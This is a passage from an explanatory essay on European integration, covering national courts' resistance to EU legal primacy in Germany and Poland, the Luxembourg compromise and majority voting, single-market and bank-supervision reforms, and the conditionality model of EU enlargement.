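Alter, though, looks at the rivalry between judges. A lower court that disagrees with a higher one normally has to give way. But if it refers the question to the Court of Justice in Luxembourg, it can get an answer that the higher court is also supposed to follow.

Gerda Kloppenburg, a German loan broker, claimed exemption from value-added tax for part of 1978. She relied on a directive, a Community law that each state has to write into its own statutes, which Germany had not yet done. Germany's federal tax court had already refused to let taxpayers rely on directives in this way. A finance court in Lower Saxony still put the question to the Court of Justice in Luxembourg, which answered in Kloppenburg's favour in 1984, and the finance court then ruled for her. The federal tax court overturned that judgment. In 1987 the German constitutional court set aside the federal tax court's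 decision, because the tax court should have sent a question to the Court of Justice instead of overruling its answer.

Higher courts accepted the primacy of European law slowly and at different times. France's top civil and criminal court accepted in 1975 that the treaty prevailed over later French laws, but its top administrative court did not do so until 1989. Alter's account of rivalry between courts explains this unevenness well, but it explains less about the Netherlands, where the constitution already let judges place treaties above statutes.

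Stone Sweet and Brunell (1998) have the broadest data. They collected almost 3,000 references that national courts made between 1961 and 1995 and compared them with trade among the member states. Countries that traded more with their partners sent more references, and references increased over time along with trade. The researchers explain this as a loop in which trade produces disputes, rulings in those disputes remove national barriers, and trade grows again. The Court's statistics show one reference in 1961, 32 in 1970, 141 in 1990 and 573 in 2024, though membership also grew from six to 27.

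The pattern is what Burley and Mattli would expect, but a larger economy would produce more lawsuits anyway. Britain fits the pattern poorly. From 1973, when it joined, to 1995, its courts sent fewer references than Dutch courts did, although Britain had about four times as many people. National judges' willingness to refer questions evidently mattered as well as the number of disputes.

Garrett is probably right that the Court could not have survived constant conflict with France and Germany. But he has trouble explaining why French and German judges came to enforce rulings that their governments had opposed. It seems impossible to explain this without considering the ambitions of litigants and judges.

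### German resistance

National constitutional courts had the most to lose from the primacy of EU law, because it placed another court above them on questions they considered their own. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, in Karlsruhe, has resisted longest and most carefully.

The first challenge to the doctrine of supremacy came from a German trading company that had forfeited part of a deposit because it had not exported all the maize its licence covered. The company argued that the Community rule violated its basic rights. In 1970 the Court of Justice ruled that Community law could not be tested against a national constitution, but said it would itself protect fundamental rights as part of the Community's general principles of law. CVCE's *Supremacy* lists this step among the doctrine's landmarks.

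This did not satisfy Germany's Federal Constitutional Court. In 1974 it ruled that as long as the Community had no proper catalogue of rights, German judges could check Community law against the rights in Germany's constitution. Lawyers call the decision *Solange*, German for "as long as". By 1986 the Court of Justice had built up its own case law on rights, probably partly in response to this threat. The German court then said it would not use its power as long as the Community protected rights about as well as Germany did.

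When it approved the Maastricht Treaty in 1993, the German court added a second reservation. It held that the states had given the EU only certain powers, so an EU act that went beyond them (an *ultra vires* act) would not bind anyone in Germany, and that the German court would decide whether an act had done so. The Court of Justice says that decision belongs to it. Both positions are reasonable. EU law would mean different things in different countries if 27 national courts each set the limits, but if only the EU's own court set them, the states would have nobody else to stop the EU from extending its powers.

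The sharpest clash was over the European Central Bank's bond purchases. From 2015 the bank bought more than €2 trillion of public-sector bonds to raise inflation. German plaintiffs objected that this was economic policy, which the treaties leave mostly to the member states. Germany's Constitutional Court asked the Court of Justice whether the purchases were lawful, and in December 2018 it ruled that they were. On 5 May 2020 the German judges, by seven votes to one, refused to accept that ruling. They called it incomprehensible and said that neither the bank nor the Court of Justice had properly weighed the effects on savers, house prices and public debt. They ordered the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, to stop taking part unless the European Central Bank could justify the purchases within three months.

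The Czech constitutional court had refused to follow a Court of Justice ruling in 2012, over pensions, and the Danish Supreme Court did the same in 2016, over severance pay. The refusal by Germany's constitutional court mattered more because Germany is the EU's largest member and the court has great prestige in other countries.

To resolve the dispute, the ECB released documents on its reasoning, and the German parliament declared itself satisfied. The Bundesbank kept buying bonds. In 2021 Germany's Constitutional Court rejected requests to enforce its ruling further. The Commission had begun proceedings against Germany, but dropped them that December after the German government formally affirmed the primacy of EU law. German institutions were able to satisfy both courts because all of them wanted to, but neither court has given up its claim to final authority.

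### The Polish tribunal

In Poland the dispute was over how judges were appointed and disciplined. In late 2015 the incoming Law and Justice party refused to recognise five appointments that the outgoing parliament had made to the Constitutional Tribunal, and the president swore in the party's candidates instead. The Tribunal, still mostly made up of earlier appointees, found that three of the rejected judges had been properly elected, but they never took their seats. Law and Justice later changed how Poland appoints and disciplines ordinary judges, and the Court of Justice ruled against several of these changes.

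The Tribunal responded with two judgments in 2021. In July it rejected the Court's power to order Poland to suspend parts of the new system. On 7 October, in a case brought by the prime minister, it declared parts of the EU treaties, as the Court interprets them, incompatible with the Polish constitution. It also denied that Polish judges could use EU law to examine whether other judges held their posts lawfully. Germany's judges had objected only to the Court's answer about a single bond programme, whereas the Polish judgments would have removed the whole subject of judicial independence from the Court's authority.

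On 18 December 2025, the Court of Justice ruled that Poland's Constitutional Tribunal had infringed EU law. A national court that doubts whether the EU has stayed within its powers may refer the question to the Court of Justice but may not decide it alone (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The Polish Constitutional Court infringed several fundamental principles of EU law*, 2025). The Court held that Poland could not invoke its constitutional identity against values it had freely accepted on joining. It also found that the Tribunal was not an independent and lawful court, because of irregularities in the appointment of three of its judges and its president. Jaraczewski and Pech (2026), in *Kangaroo Courts and EU Law*, welcome the clear finding but ask whether the Court should have treated such a body's decisions as judgments at all.

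The first part of the ruling applies well beyond Poland. *ECJ Reprimands Polish Constitutional Court and Denies its Independence* (Wahl, 2026) interprets it to mean that no constitutional court may override the primacy of EU law on the grounds of national identity or because the EU has allegedly exceeded its powers. Germany's constitutional court reserves the right to do so on both grounds.

The Tribunal replied that the ruling rested on a false premise, the primacy of European law, according to Brussels Signal's *EU's top court rules that Polish Constitutional Court is illegitimate* (2025). On 10 September 2026, a panel of five went further and held that no Polish court is bound by the Court of Justice's interpretation on the appointment of judges, as Wprost's *TK uderzył w kompetencje TSUE* (2026) reports. Critics objected that two of the five held disputed seats.

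By then Poland had a government that agreed with the Court of Justice. Donald Tusk's coalition, in office since December 2023, relies on the European rulings to justify ignoring the Tribunal. Parliament elected eight new judges to the Tribunal in 2026, but President Karol Nawrocki, an ally of Law and Justice, refused to swear in five of them. *What is at stake in Poland's constitutional tribunal dispute?* (Szczerbiak, 2026) describes how the new judges entered the building under state protection at the end of October and suspended the Tribunal's president, Bogdan Święczkowski. The government calls this a painful repair of the rule of law, while its opponents call it a coup and point out that the constitution requires judges to take their oath before the president.

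Poland's Supreme Court sided with the president on 18 November. Notes from Poland's *Polish Supreme Court rejects government's position on Constitutional Tribunal* (2026) reports the court found that only judges sworn in by the president can give valid rulings, and that those rulings count even if the government does not publish them. The government has left 85 rulings unpublished. The justice minister replied that the Supreme Court's resolution was void because unlawfully appointed judges had issued it.

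*Tysiące spraw czekają w TK* (Rzeczpospolita, 2026) reports that the eight new judges met on 4 December to divide up a backlog of cases, while Święczkowski still claimed to be in charge. The Court of Justice has won the Polish government's support, but it is still unsettled whose judgments Polish officials should obey. Szczerbiak fears a lasting double system in which people accept or reject a court's authority depending on which party they support.

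### What the Court needs from national judges

The Court of Justice has no police, so it relies on the judge who asked a question to apply its answer. Judges must also be free to ask, because the Court never learns of the questions they are too afraid to send. Agence Europe's *Polish judges' disciplinary regime infringes EU law, reiterates Court of Justice* describes a July 2021 ruling in which the Court found that Polish judges risked disciplinary proceedings for sending it a question.

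The national judge must then be willing to rule against the state, and the government must be used to complying when it loses in its own courts. The six founding states already had independent courts, and governments that generally obeyed them, before the Van Gend en Loos case. The Court of Justice relied on this existing obedience. If a government chooses which of its own judges to obey, referring a case to the Court of Justice adds little, and the Commission has to fall back on suing the state.

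## How regulation moved to Brussels: the single market and bank supervision

A court can remove a national rule that breaks a treaty, but it cannot write a common rule to replace it. In the European Economic Community, ministers wrote the common rules, and until the end of 1965 their most important decisions needed the agreement of all six governments. From 1 January 1966 the treaty would let a majority fix grain prices, approve trade agreements or free the movement of capital, and de Gaulle set out to prevent this.

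### The empty chair

The Commission gave de Gaulle his opportunity in March 1965, when its German president, Walter Hallstein, proposed that European funds gradually pay for the whole common farm policy, that import duties go directly into a European budget, and that the European Parliament gain a say over the spending. France wanted only the farm money. Van Middelaar (2008) recounts in *Spanning the River* that Hallstein announced the package to the Parliament before submitting it to the governments. Hallstein had just returned from Washington, where he had stayed in the residence for visiting heads of state.

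The arrangement for farm finance ran out on 1 July. Italy, West Germany and the Netherlands would not renew it without discussing the rest of the package, and the talks failed that night. Within a week, de Gaulle had recalled his representatives. He privately called the farm quarrel an unexpected pretext. Van Middelaar concludes that de Gaulle wanted a rupture so that he could block majority voting.

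France left its seat in the Council empty for nearly seven months. The other five governments went on meeting and signed a secret pledge not to change the treaty. French farmers feared for their subsidies, and their largest federation called for a vote against de Gaulle in the presidential election that December. He won only 44% in the first round. He won the runoff, but by then France had agreed to talk.

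The six governments met in Luxembourg in January 1966. France brought a list of complaints about the Commission, including one about the ceremony with which Hallstein received foreign ambassadors. It also wanted a promise that ministers would not vote on a question if any government called it vital. The other five refused to make that promise. The EEC Council's *Final Communiqué of the extraordinary session of the Council* (1966) sets out the Luxembourg compromise, which ended the crisis. When very important interests were at stake, ministers would try "within a reasonable time" to find a solution that all could accept. France added that discussion must continue until everyone agreed. The six noted that they differed on what to do if they could not agree, and resumed work.

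The text of the compromise gave no government a veto, but governments soon behaved as if it had. They invoked it perhaps ten times in fifteen years, and the five that had refused France a veto were among those that did. These few cases were enough to make almost every decision unanimous, even on minor matters, and hundreds of Commission proposals stalled. Van Middelaar cites a Belgian diplomat's estimate that the Council voted between six and ten times from 1966 to 1974, about 35 times in the next five years and about 90 times from 1980 to 1984.

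At a Paris summit in 1974, the heads of government promised to stop requiring unanimity on every question. Golub and Ovádek (2024), in *Informal procedures, institutional change, and EU decision-making*, describe this as an informal agreement to renounce an earlier informal agreement, and van Middelaar thinks it had little effect. A clearer break came in May 1982, when Britain tried to block farm prices it had already accepted to gain ground in a separate budget dispute. The Belgian chair held the vote anyway, France sided with the majority, and Britain lost.

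Scholars disagree about how much harm the veto did. *The legacy of the Luxembourg Compromise, 1966–1986*, from the Max Planck Institute for Legal History and Legal Theory, describes the usual view that two decades of vetoes helped to paralyse the Community. Yet records of legislation from 1974 onwards show that the Council kept passing laws through the 1970s. Comparing its speed before and after is also harder than it looks. Golub's *Survival Analysis and European Union Decision-making* (2007) found serious errors of method in all four earlier studies that used one common technique.

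Van Middelaar defends the Luxembourg compromise on the grounds that the Community could not make a government carry out a decision it had opposed. If a majority had cut German grain prices, someone would still have had to impose the cut on German farmers. In his view, the compromise let the six preserve the treaty and keep France in the Community. This is a good defence of what ministers did in 1966, when the Community might otherwise have broken up. It is a weaker defence of the later habit of blocking decisions, because governments were soon holding up matters that nobody considered vital.

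### Cassis de Dijon

Product standards were affected most, because the treaty itself required unanimity on them. Each country had its own rules for products such as jam, sausages and electric plugs, so a manufacturer might need a different version for every market. The Commission tried to replace these rules with common ones, product by product, but any government could block a proposal. Rules on professional qualifications were no easier to agree on. The Commission proposed a law on architects in 1967, and ministers didn't pass it until 1985.

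The Court of Justice found a way around this in a case about a French blackcurrant liqueur. The German firm Rewe wanted to import Cassis de Dijon, which contained between 15% and 20% alcohol, but German law required fruit liqueurs to contain at least 25%. The rule applied to German drinks too, so it did not openly discriminate against foreign ones. Germany argued that the rule protected health, because weak spirits would accustom people to drinking, and that it protected buyers from getting less alcohol than they expected.

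In February 1979 the Court rejected both arguments, noting that a label could tell buyers how strong the drink was. Because of direct effect, Rewe could rely on this ruling in a German court. The Court also set out the principle now called mutual recognition, under which a member state should normally admit goods lawfully made and sold in another. It may refuse only if its own rule is necessary for a purpose such as public health, tax inspection, fair trading or consumer protection. In 1987 the Court applied similar reasoning to Germany's beer law, which reserved the name "Bier" for drinks made from malted barley, hops, yeast and water. Germany could not shut out beer made to other recipes, though its own brewers could keep using the old one.

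Before 1979, a government that blocked a common standard kept its own rule and could go on excluding foreign goods. Under mutual recognition, it might have to admit those goods anyway, even though it had no say in the standards they were made to. Blocking became a poor way to protect domestic producers, so some governments that had resisted common standards now had reason to want them.

The Commission concluded that common laws need not describe every product in detail. They could set essential requirements, such as that a toy must not poison a child, and leave the rest to technical bodies and mutual recognition. But a country could still exclude goods if it had a good safety reason, as it often did with medicines, cars and machinery. The Community still needed legislation for those goods, which required votes.

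### The Single European Act

Jacques Delors, a former French finance minister, became president of the Commission in January 1985. That June his British colleague Lord Cockfield published a programme of about 280 measures to remove the remaining barriers between national markets by the end of 1992. Sandholtz and Zysman (1989), in *1992*, group the measures by type, with technical standards the largest group. Other measures opened government contracts to foreign bidders, freed transport and financial services, or ended tax checks at borders.

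Few of these measures would have passed if each had needed unanimity. At a summit in Milan the same month, the Italian chair called a vote on whether to hold a conference to amend the treaty. Britain, Denmark and Greece voted against and lost. They could still have refused to sign the resulting amendments, but all three signed.

The Single European Act took effect in July 1987. It let the Council pass most single-market laws by qualified majority, though tax, the free movement of people and the rights of employees still required unanimity. An outvoted government could in some cases keep its own stricter rules, for example to protect health or the environment. The article that introduced this majority voting, since renumbered, is now the main legal basis of the EU's AI Act.

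The treaty did not mention the Luxembourg compromise. In 1987 the Council changed its own procedures to let a majority of its members insist on a vote, so a government that wanted to block a law now had to find allies. French and British politicians argued well into the 1990s that the compromise still applied, since nobody had revoked it.

### A vote under today's rules

A proposal now needs votes from at least 15 of the 27 states, together representing at least 65% of the EU's population. In January 2026 the governments voted on a trade agreement with Mercosur, a South American bloc that includes Brazil and Argentina. France opposed it, as did many farmers across Europe. The table uses the populations in the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU, Euratom) 2025/2427* (2025), which apply to votes held in 2026.

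| Position | States | Population | Share of EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| In favour | 21 | 309,991,534 | 68.6% |
| Against: France, Poland, Hungary, Austria, Ireland | 5 | 130,271,317 | 28.8% |
| Abstaining: Belgium | 1 | 11,900,123 | 2.6% |
| Needed in favour | 15 | 293,905,933 | 65.0% |

Only votes in favour count towards the majority, so Belgium's abstention had the same effect as a vote against. The supporters easily had enough states, and the Irish broadcaster RTÉ called the majority comfortable, but they cleared the population threshold by only about 16 million people. Il Sole 24 Ore quoted the Berlin researcher Nicolai von Ondarza, who thought it unusual to take such a significant step with so small a majority, especially without France.

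The agreement's opponents needed a blocking minority of at least four states with more than 35% of the EU's population, or about 158.3 million people. They had six states with 142.2 million people. Germany, Italy, Spain, Romania or the Netherlands could each have made up the difference by abstaining, but Czechia, the next largest, was too small.

Italy had kept the agreement from getting a qualified majority in December. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen then offered changes to the farm budget and rules to win Italy over, according to The Brussels Times' *EU governments approve controversial Mersocur trade deal after 25 years of talks*. Without Italy, the agreement's supporters in January would have represented only 55.4% of the EU's population.

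Because a blocking minority must include at least four states, the largest three cannot block a proposal alone. Germany, France and Italy have 46.8% of the EU's population, but if only they vote against a proposal, it passes. Small states can block a proposal if enough of them oppose it. The thirteen smallest have less than a tenth of the population, but if they all refuse, only 14 states are left to vote in favour, one fewer than required.

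In 1965, while France was boycotting the Council, de Gaulle warned that a majority could take away whatever France had won for its farmers. Sixty years later, other governments outvoted France on farm imports, and France did not repeat the boycott.

### Who brought the veto down

Political scientists soon disagreed about why governments gave up vetoes in 1986 that they had guarded since 1966. Sandholtz and Zysman begin with the relative decline of the United States and the rise of Japan. These changes, along with the failure of national remedies, made European governments open to a new approach, which the Commission proposed with support from large firms. Wisse Dekker, the head of the Dutch electronics company Philips, had his own plan for simpler border formalities, aligned value-added tax, common technical standards and open government purchasing, and Cockfield's programme included all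 four.

Moravcsik rejects this explanation in *Negotiating the Single European Act* (1991). He attributes the treaty to a bargain among France, West Germany and Britain. Two developments made the bargain possible. The first was a change in French economic policy. François Mitterrand's Socialist government had tried to spend its way out of a recession, and by 1983 it had to choose between austerity and leaving the European Monetary System, which tied European currencies together. Mitterrand's advisers persuaded him that leaving would require just as much austerity, so France stayed, and its economic policy moved closer to those of Germany and Britain. The second was a threat by France and Germany to go ahead with a "two-track" Europe and leave Britain on the slower track.

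The order of events fits Moravcsik's account better. Britain had been pressing for freer trade in services since 1981, and Mitterrand made his case for reform to the European Parliament in May 1984, when Delors was still a French minister. The limits of the treaty also fit Moravcsik's account better. Majority voting applied to the single market, which Britain wanted, but hardly to monetary or social policy, where Delors hoped for much more.

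The contents of the programme are harder to credit to governments, which had promised a common market since 1957 without drawing up anything like Cockfield's list. The Commission had also been cultivating business for years. Salén and Ballor, in *Business Forums and Industrial Policy*, describe how it convened the heads of technology firms as advisers in the 1970s and 1980s. The Commission's influence may therefore have begun well before Delors arrived, in which case it helped create the business pressure that Sandholtz and Zysman emphasise.

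Both accounts include the failure of national economic policies and the French left's change of course. They differ mainly on whether governments would have agreed the treaty without an active Commission. They probably would have, since the three largest all wanted freer trade by 1984. A detailed programme with a deadline seems much less likely without the Commission, and governments might then have had majority voting but few proposals to use it on.

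### Weak banks and weak states

The single market included banking. A bank with a licence in one country could open branches in all the others, and after 1999 much of its business was in a shared currency. But national authorities still supervised the banks, and national governments still paid when banks failed.

This arrangement became dangerous after 2008. Ireland guaranteed its banks that year, and the cost left the government needing a rescue of its own in 2010. Banks also held large amounts of their own government's debt, so when investors doubted a government, its bonds lost value and its banks grew weaker. The government then seemed more likely to have to rescue them, which increased investors' doubts. In December 2011 the ECB offered banks cheap long-term loans, which calmed the markets for Spanish and Italian debt. But *Failing forward?* (Jones, Kelemen and Meunier, 2021) explains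 that the loans tied banks and their governments more closely together and led to a new crisis the following summer.

In June 2012 Spain asked its partners for up to €100 billion to rescue its banks. A loan to the Spanish government would add to a debt that already worried investors, so Spain and Italy wanted the euro countries' new rescue fund, the European Stability Mechanism, to put money directly into banks. The German chancellor, Angela Merkel, agreed to consider this only once a common supervisor was in place. Germany did not want to pay for banks that other countries' supervisors had treated leniently. In September the German, Dutch and Finnish finance ministers added that the fund should not cover losses from before the common supervisor took over.

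The existing treaty allowed governments to give the ECB supervisory tasks, but only by unanimous vote, so Germany could insist on its terms. It also wanted to keep its many local savings banks under German supervisors, and it largely succeeded. The ECB would directly supervise banks with more than €30 billion in assets, along with some smaller ones that were important in their own countries. National authorities would supervise the rest, though the ECB could take over the supervision of any of these banks if necessary.

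On 4 November 2014 the ECB became the direct supervisor of about 120 banking groups, which held more than four-fifths of the euro area's banking assets. It can set how much capital a bank must hold, send inspectors, remove managers and impose fines. It also grants and withdraws licences for all banks in the euro area. A government can no longer tell its own supervisor to be lenient with a large national bank.

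Governments had handed over bank supervision in return for a promise of direct aid to banks, but the countries that had asked for the aid never got it. When Cypriot banks failed in 2013, the other governments ruled it out, and the rescue fund never used its power to provide it.

### Failing forward or stuck

Jones, Kelemen and Meunier see a wider pattern in episodes like this one, which they first described in a 2016 article on the euro, also called *Failing Forward?*. Governments that want different things settle for the least they can all accept, which leaves a common institution with gaps. Many of them know the deal will not be enough. The gaps help cause a crisis, officials and interest groups press for more powers to close them, and governments agree to another minimal deal. Each deal looks inadequate, but together they deepen integration over time. Jones, Kelemen and Meunier take their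 account of the bargaining from Moravcsik and their account of the pressure between bargains from Haas.

Fritz Scharpf, a German political scientist, had reached a gloomier conclusion in *The Joint-Decision Trap* (1988). He compared the Community with German federalism, where the states and the federal government had to agree on joint programmes. If every government must consent to reform or end a common policy, the few that benefit from it can keep it in place indefinitely, even when most dislike it. His European example was the farm policy, under which the Community kept paying for unwanted surpluses.

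The history of bank supervision up to 2014 supports the argument made by Jones and co-authors. Economists had warned about a gap in the euro's design, the gap made a crisis worse, and governments then filled part of it. They escaped Scharpf's trap because doing nothing had become the most frightening choice, with several governments fearing that the euro would break up. The Court's 1979 liqueur ruling had also made failing to agree worse for governments, though much less dramatically.

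Since 2014 the evidence for the trap has looked stronger. Governments did create a common authority and a bank-financed fund to wind up failing banks. But when the Commission proposed common deposit insurance in 2015, Germany objected that its savers might end up paying for risky banks elsewhere, and ten years later governments had still not agreed. They could tolerate the existing arrangement, and no crisis had forced them to change it.

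Jones, Kelemen and Meunier expect a failure to lead to further integration mainly when a crisis threatens many states at once, the EU already has some power in the field, and going back would be expensive. The last condition was missing in the coal glut of 1958–59, when each government could afford to deal with its own mines. Returning to national currencies in 2012 would have cost far more.

The pandemic was another severe test. In 2020 governments agreed to borrow together on a large scale, which they had refused to do during the euro crisis. In the three scholars' journal issue, Martin Rhodes argues that this went well beyond a minimal deal, while David Howarth and Lucia Quaglia point out that the common fund was too small for the euro's needs and officially temporary. The three editors also worry that repeated half-measures could turn voters against the EU, though they acknowledge that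 public support recovered after the euro crisis.

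## Enlargement: why states accept the rules in order to join

In the 1960s, de Gaulle fought majority voting inside the Community and also kept Britain out of it. Britain had declined to join the coal and steel talks in 1950. In 1956 it proposed a looser free trade area, in which each country would set its own tariffs on goods from the rest of the world, but France ended the talks in 1958. Britain then founded the European Free Trade Association with six smaller countries in 1960, and applied to join the Community the next year.

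Britain changed its mind partly because the six founding members' economies were growing faster. The economists Nauro Campos and Fabrizio Coricelli calculate that British income per head was almost a third above the founders' average in 1950 and about a tenth below it by 1973.

De Gaulle refused Britain's application in January 1963. He described Britain as an island tied by trade to distant countries, and warned that its entry would lead to an Atlantic community under American direction. Moravcsik suspects he was more concerned that Britain, which bought cheap food from the Commonwealth, might spoil the common farm policy before France had secured the money for it. Harold Wilson's government applied again in 1967, and de Gaulle refused before negotiations began. The other five members wanted to go ahead both times, but admission needed every member's consent.

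After de Gaulle resigned in 1969, the six members agreed to hold membership talks, but first they settled rules on the budget and fishing among themselves. In April 1970 they decided that import duties and farm levies would go to the Community budget. Britain imported more from outside the Community than they did and had a small farm sector, so it would pay in a lot and get little back. The six also agreed on equal access to one another's fishing waters on the day that talks opened with Britain, Ireland, Denmark and Norway, which all had rich fishing grounds. Britain accepted both rules, with time to adjust, and joined in 1973. It complained about the budget until it won a rebate in 1984. Norway's voters rejected membership, partly because of the fishing rule.

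| Year | Who joined or left | Members afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1973 | Britain, Ireland, Denmark | 9 |
| 1981 | Greece | 10 |
| 1986 | Spain, Portugal | 12 |
| 1995 | Austria, Finland, Sweden | 15 |
| 2004 | Cyprus, Czechia, Estonia, Hungary, Latvia, Lithuania, Malta, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia | 25 |
| 2007 | Bulgaria, Romania | 27 |
| 2013 | Croatia | 28 |
| 2020 | Britain left | 27 |

### What an applicant has to do

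Article 49 of the Treaty on European Union lets any European state apply if it respects values such as democracy, the rule of law and human rights. Morocco applied in 1987, and the governments turned it down because it is not in Europe. The fuller conditions date from a summit in Copenhagen in June 1993, when the countries of the former Soviet bloc were asking to join. Under these Copenhagen criteria, a new member must have:

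- stable institutions that guarantee democracy, the rule of law, human rights and the protection of minorities;
- a working market economy that can cope with competition inside the EU;
- the ability to take on the obligations of membership, which means adopting and applying the whole body of EU law, the acquis.

The leaders at Copenhagen added that the EU's own capacity to absorb new members mattered too. No applicant can do much about that one.

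A candidate has to accept the acquis, so the negotiations are mostly about how fast it does so and which temporary exceptions it or the existing members get. The process runs roughly as follows.

1. The country applies, the Commission gives its opinion, and the member governments decide whether to make it a candidate and open talks.
2. The Commission compares the country's laws with the acquis, which it divides for this purpose into 33 chapters on subjects such as taxation, food safety and public procurement. The chapters form six groups, called clusters.
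3. The governments open a cluster once the candidate has met any opening conditions. The cluster on fundamentals, which includes the courts and the fight against corruption, opens first and closes last.
4. When the candidate has met a chapter's closing conditions, the governments close it provisionally. As The Brussels Times' *Montenegro nears EU accession goal as two more negotiation chapters closed* (2026) explains, no chapter is final until all of them are agreed, and the EU may go back to one if necessary.
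5. The Council approves the application, the European Parliament gives its consent, and the candidate signs an accession treaty that every member state must ratify.

The member governments take all these decisions unanimously. With six clusters to open and 33 chapters to close, any one government has about forty chances to stop a candidate before the treaty is ready to sign. A candidate can pass the laws the EU wants and still be blocked by a neighbouring member state over an unrelated grievance.

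### The external incentives model

Candidates do a lot of work, some of it painful, for a reward that may never come. The best-known explanation of when they will do it is the external incentives model, developed by Frank Schimmelfennig of ETH Zurich and Ulrich Sedelmeier of the London School of Economics and described in *The Europeanization of Eastern Europe* (2017). The model takes its view of bargaining from Moravcsik. The EU usually needs a deal less than the candidate does, and this advantage lets it use conditionality, which means offering a reward only to a country that meets its conditions. If the country falls short, the EU normally just withholds the reward.

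Under the model, this works better when the reward is large and near. Membership brings money and votes, so the EU can get more reform by offering it than by offering a trade agreement. The conditions should be clear, because a government that is unsure what the EU wants may pass the wrong law or wait. The government must also believe that it will get in if it complies and stay out if it does not. Finally, a government is less likely to comply if doing so would lose it votes, anger interest groups or, in some cases, remove it from power.

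Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier put all this in words. As shorthand, let *R* be the value of the reward and *C* the cost of meeting the conditions. Let *p* be the chance of getting in after complying, *q* the chance of getting in without complying, *t* the years until entry, and *d* the fraction of its value that a reward keeps for each year of waiting. Complying is then worth *p* × *d*ᵗ × *R* − *C*, and not complying is worth *q* × *d*ᵗ × *R*. A government complies if the first is larger, that is, if

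(*p* − *q*) × *d*ᵗ × *R* > *C*

A believable promise means a high *p*, and a believable threat means a low *q*. Unclear conditions lower *p*, because a government can then work hard and still miss the target. Nobody has measured these quantities, so the inequality only helps to make the argument clearer. The numbers in the next table are invented and assume a reward of 100, a cost of 30 and a loss of 5% for each year of waiting.

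| Invented case | *p* | *q* | Years | Left side | Complies at a cost of 30? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm promise, near date | 0.9 | 0.1 | 6 | 58.8 | Yes |
| Firm promise, distant date | 0.9 | 0.1 | 15 | 37.1 | Yes |
| Doubtful promise, near date | 0.4 | 0.1 | 6 | 22.1 | No |
| Doubtful promise, distant date | 0.4 | 0.1 | 15 | 13.9 | No |
| Firm promise, empty threat | 0.9 | 0.8 | 6 | 7.4 | No |

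The last row matters because a country that expects to get in whatever it does has little reason to reform. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier also point out that if the EU hardly needs a country, its threat to keep that country out is believable, but its promise to let it in is less so.

A loss of 5% a year is probably too low for politicians, who bear the burden now and may be out of office when the reward arrives. At 20% a year, the first case in the table is worth only 21, and the government refuses. This is one reason to offer smaller rewards along the way.

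### The entrants of 2004

The model worked well for the countries it was designed to explain. Schimmelfennig, Sedelmeier and their colleagues found that the former communist countries adopted EU rules only patchily before the EU offered them membership, and much more thoroughly afterwards. Credibility mattered most. Domestic cost mattered mainly for the political conditions, such as treating minorities or the opposition fairly, and clarity mainly for the detailed policy rules.

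Slovakia is the usual example of the threat of exclusion at work. In 1997 the EU decided to open talks with Poland, Hungary, Czechia, Slovenia, Estonia and Cyprus. It left out Slovakia, whose prime minister, Vladimír Mečiar, had been bullying the opposition and the president. Meeting the EU's conditions would have meant giving up the methods that kept Mečiar in power, and he did not meet them. A broad coalition replaced him after the 1998 election. Slovakia began talks in 2000 and joined with the others in 2004. Slovak voters had plenty of other reasons to be tired of Mečiar, so the EU was only partly responsible for the change. But the new government knew what it had to do to join, and the EU admitted Slovakia once it had done so.

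Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier tested two other explanations and found that they mattered mainly where the EU was not offering membership in return. One is that these countries wanted to be Western democracies with market economies and would have copied EU rules anyway. The other is that years of meetings with EU officials persuaded them the rules were right. The two researchers also dropped one of their early assumptions, that EU conditions are always a burden on the government. Some ministers were glad to have Brussels to blame for reforms they wanted.

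The model also predicted that new members would comply less with EU rules once they had joined. Some countries did comply less with democratic rules, but compliance with single-market law mostly did not decline.

### Turkey and the Western Balkans

The EU also offered full membership to Turkey and the countries of the Western Balkans, but they reformed more slowly than Poland. The size of the reward alone therefore doesn't explain how fast states reform. The largest difference Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier find is in how credible the promise of membership was.

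Turkey became an official candidate in 1999 and reformed quickly for several years, for example by abolishing the death penalty. The AKP, which won the 2002 election, had its own reasons to weaken the army and the old state elite, so it gave up little by reforming. The EU opened negotiations in 2005, but it called them "open-ended" and allowed for permanent exceptions. Austria and France announced that they would hold referendums on Turkish entry. In polls between 2005 and 2010, 55–59% of EU citizens opposed Turkish entry, and most said they would still oppose it if Turkey met every condition. Cyprus, which had joined in 2004 while still divided, helped to freeze about half of the negotiating chapters.

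Turkish reform slowed after 2005 and reversed after about 2010. This fits the model, but the order of cause and effect is hard to establish. EU governments had become less supportive of Turkish membership partly because Turkey refused to open its ports to Cyprus, and a prime minister who was gathering power at home might have turned away from the EU anyway.

Macedonia is a better test because its accession stalled for reasons unrelated to its reforms. It applied in 2004, became a candidate in 2005 and passed enough laws for the Commission to recommend opening talks. Greece blocked the talks from 2009 because it objected to the country's name, which it shares with a Greek region. Reform slowed from 2010. Nikola Gruevski's government tightened its hold on the state, and in 2015 a scandal over mass wiretapping exposed the extent of its control. An EU commissioner admitted in 2017 that the EU's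 handling of the name dispute had not helped to stabilise the country.

A new government changed the country's name to North Macedonia in 2019, which did it considerable political damage. France then held up the accession talks, and Bulgaria vetoed them in 2020 in a dispute over history and language. Bulgaria lifted its veto in 2022 on condition that North Macedonia write its Bulgarian minority into its constitution. The Brussels Times' *EU candidates accelerate, but stark contrasts persist in accession progress* (2026) reports that North Macedonia still has not done so. Its government has good reason to hesitate over another concession, because its predecessors made one and did not get what they were promised.

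Meeting the EU's demands was also harder in this region. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier note that its countries started much further from EU standards than Poland or Hungary had, and several had recently been at war. The EU asked for things it had never asked of Poland, such as handing over war crimes suspects. In Bosnia and Kosovo, where the state itself was weak, so many things hindered reform that the model can't show which ones mattered.

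Dependence on the EU made less difference than one might expect. In 2016 the EU accounted for almost three-quarters of the Western Balkans' trade, while China and Russia accounted for about 5% each. But the region supplied about 1% of the EU's imports, so the EU could make these countries wait with little harm to itself, which was part of their problem.

The same governments accepted painful conditions when the reward was close and fairly certain. Croatia helped the war crimes tribunal in The Hague pursue a wanted general, Ante Gotovina, when the start of its membership talks depended on it. As those talks neared their end, it had a former prime minister from the ruling party arrested for corruption. Serbia began talks with Kosovo in order to become a candidate. The offer of visa-free travel was also effective, though it was a much smaller reward than membership, because it was available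 soon and voters cared about it.

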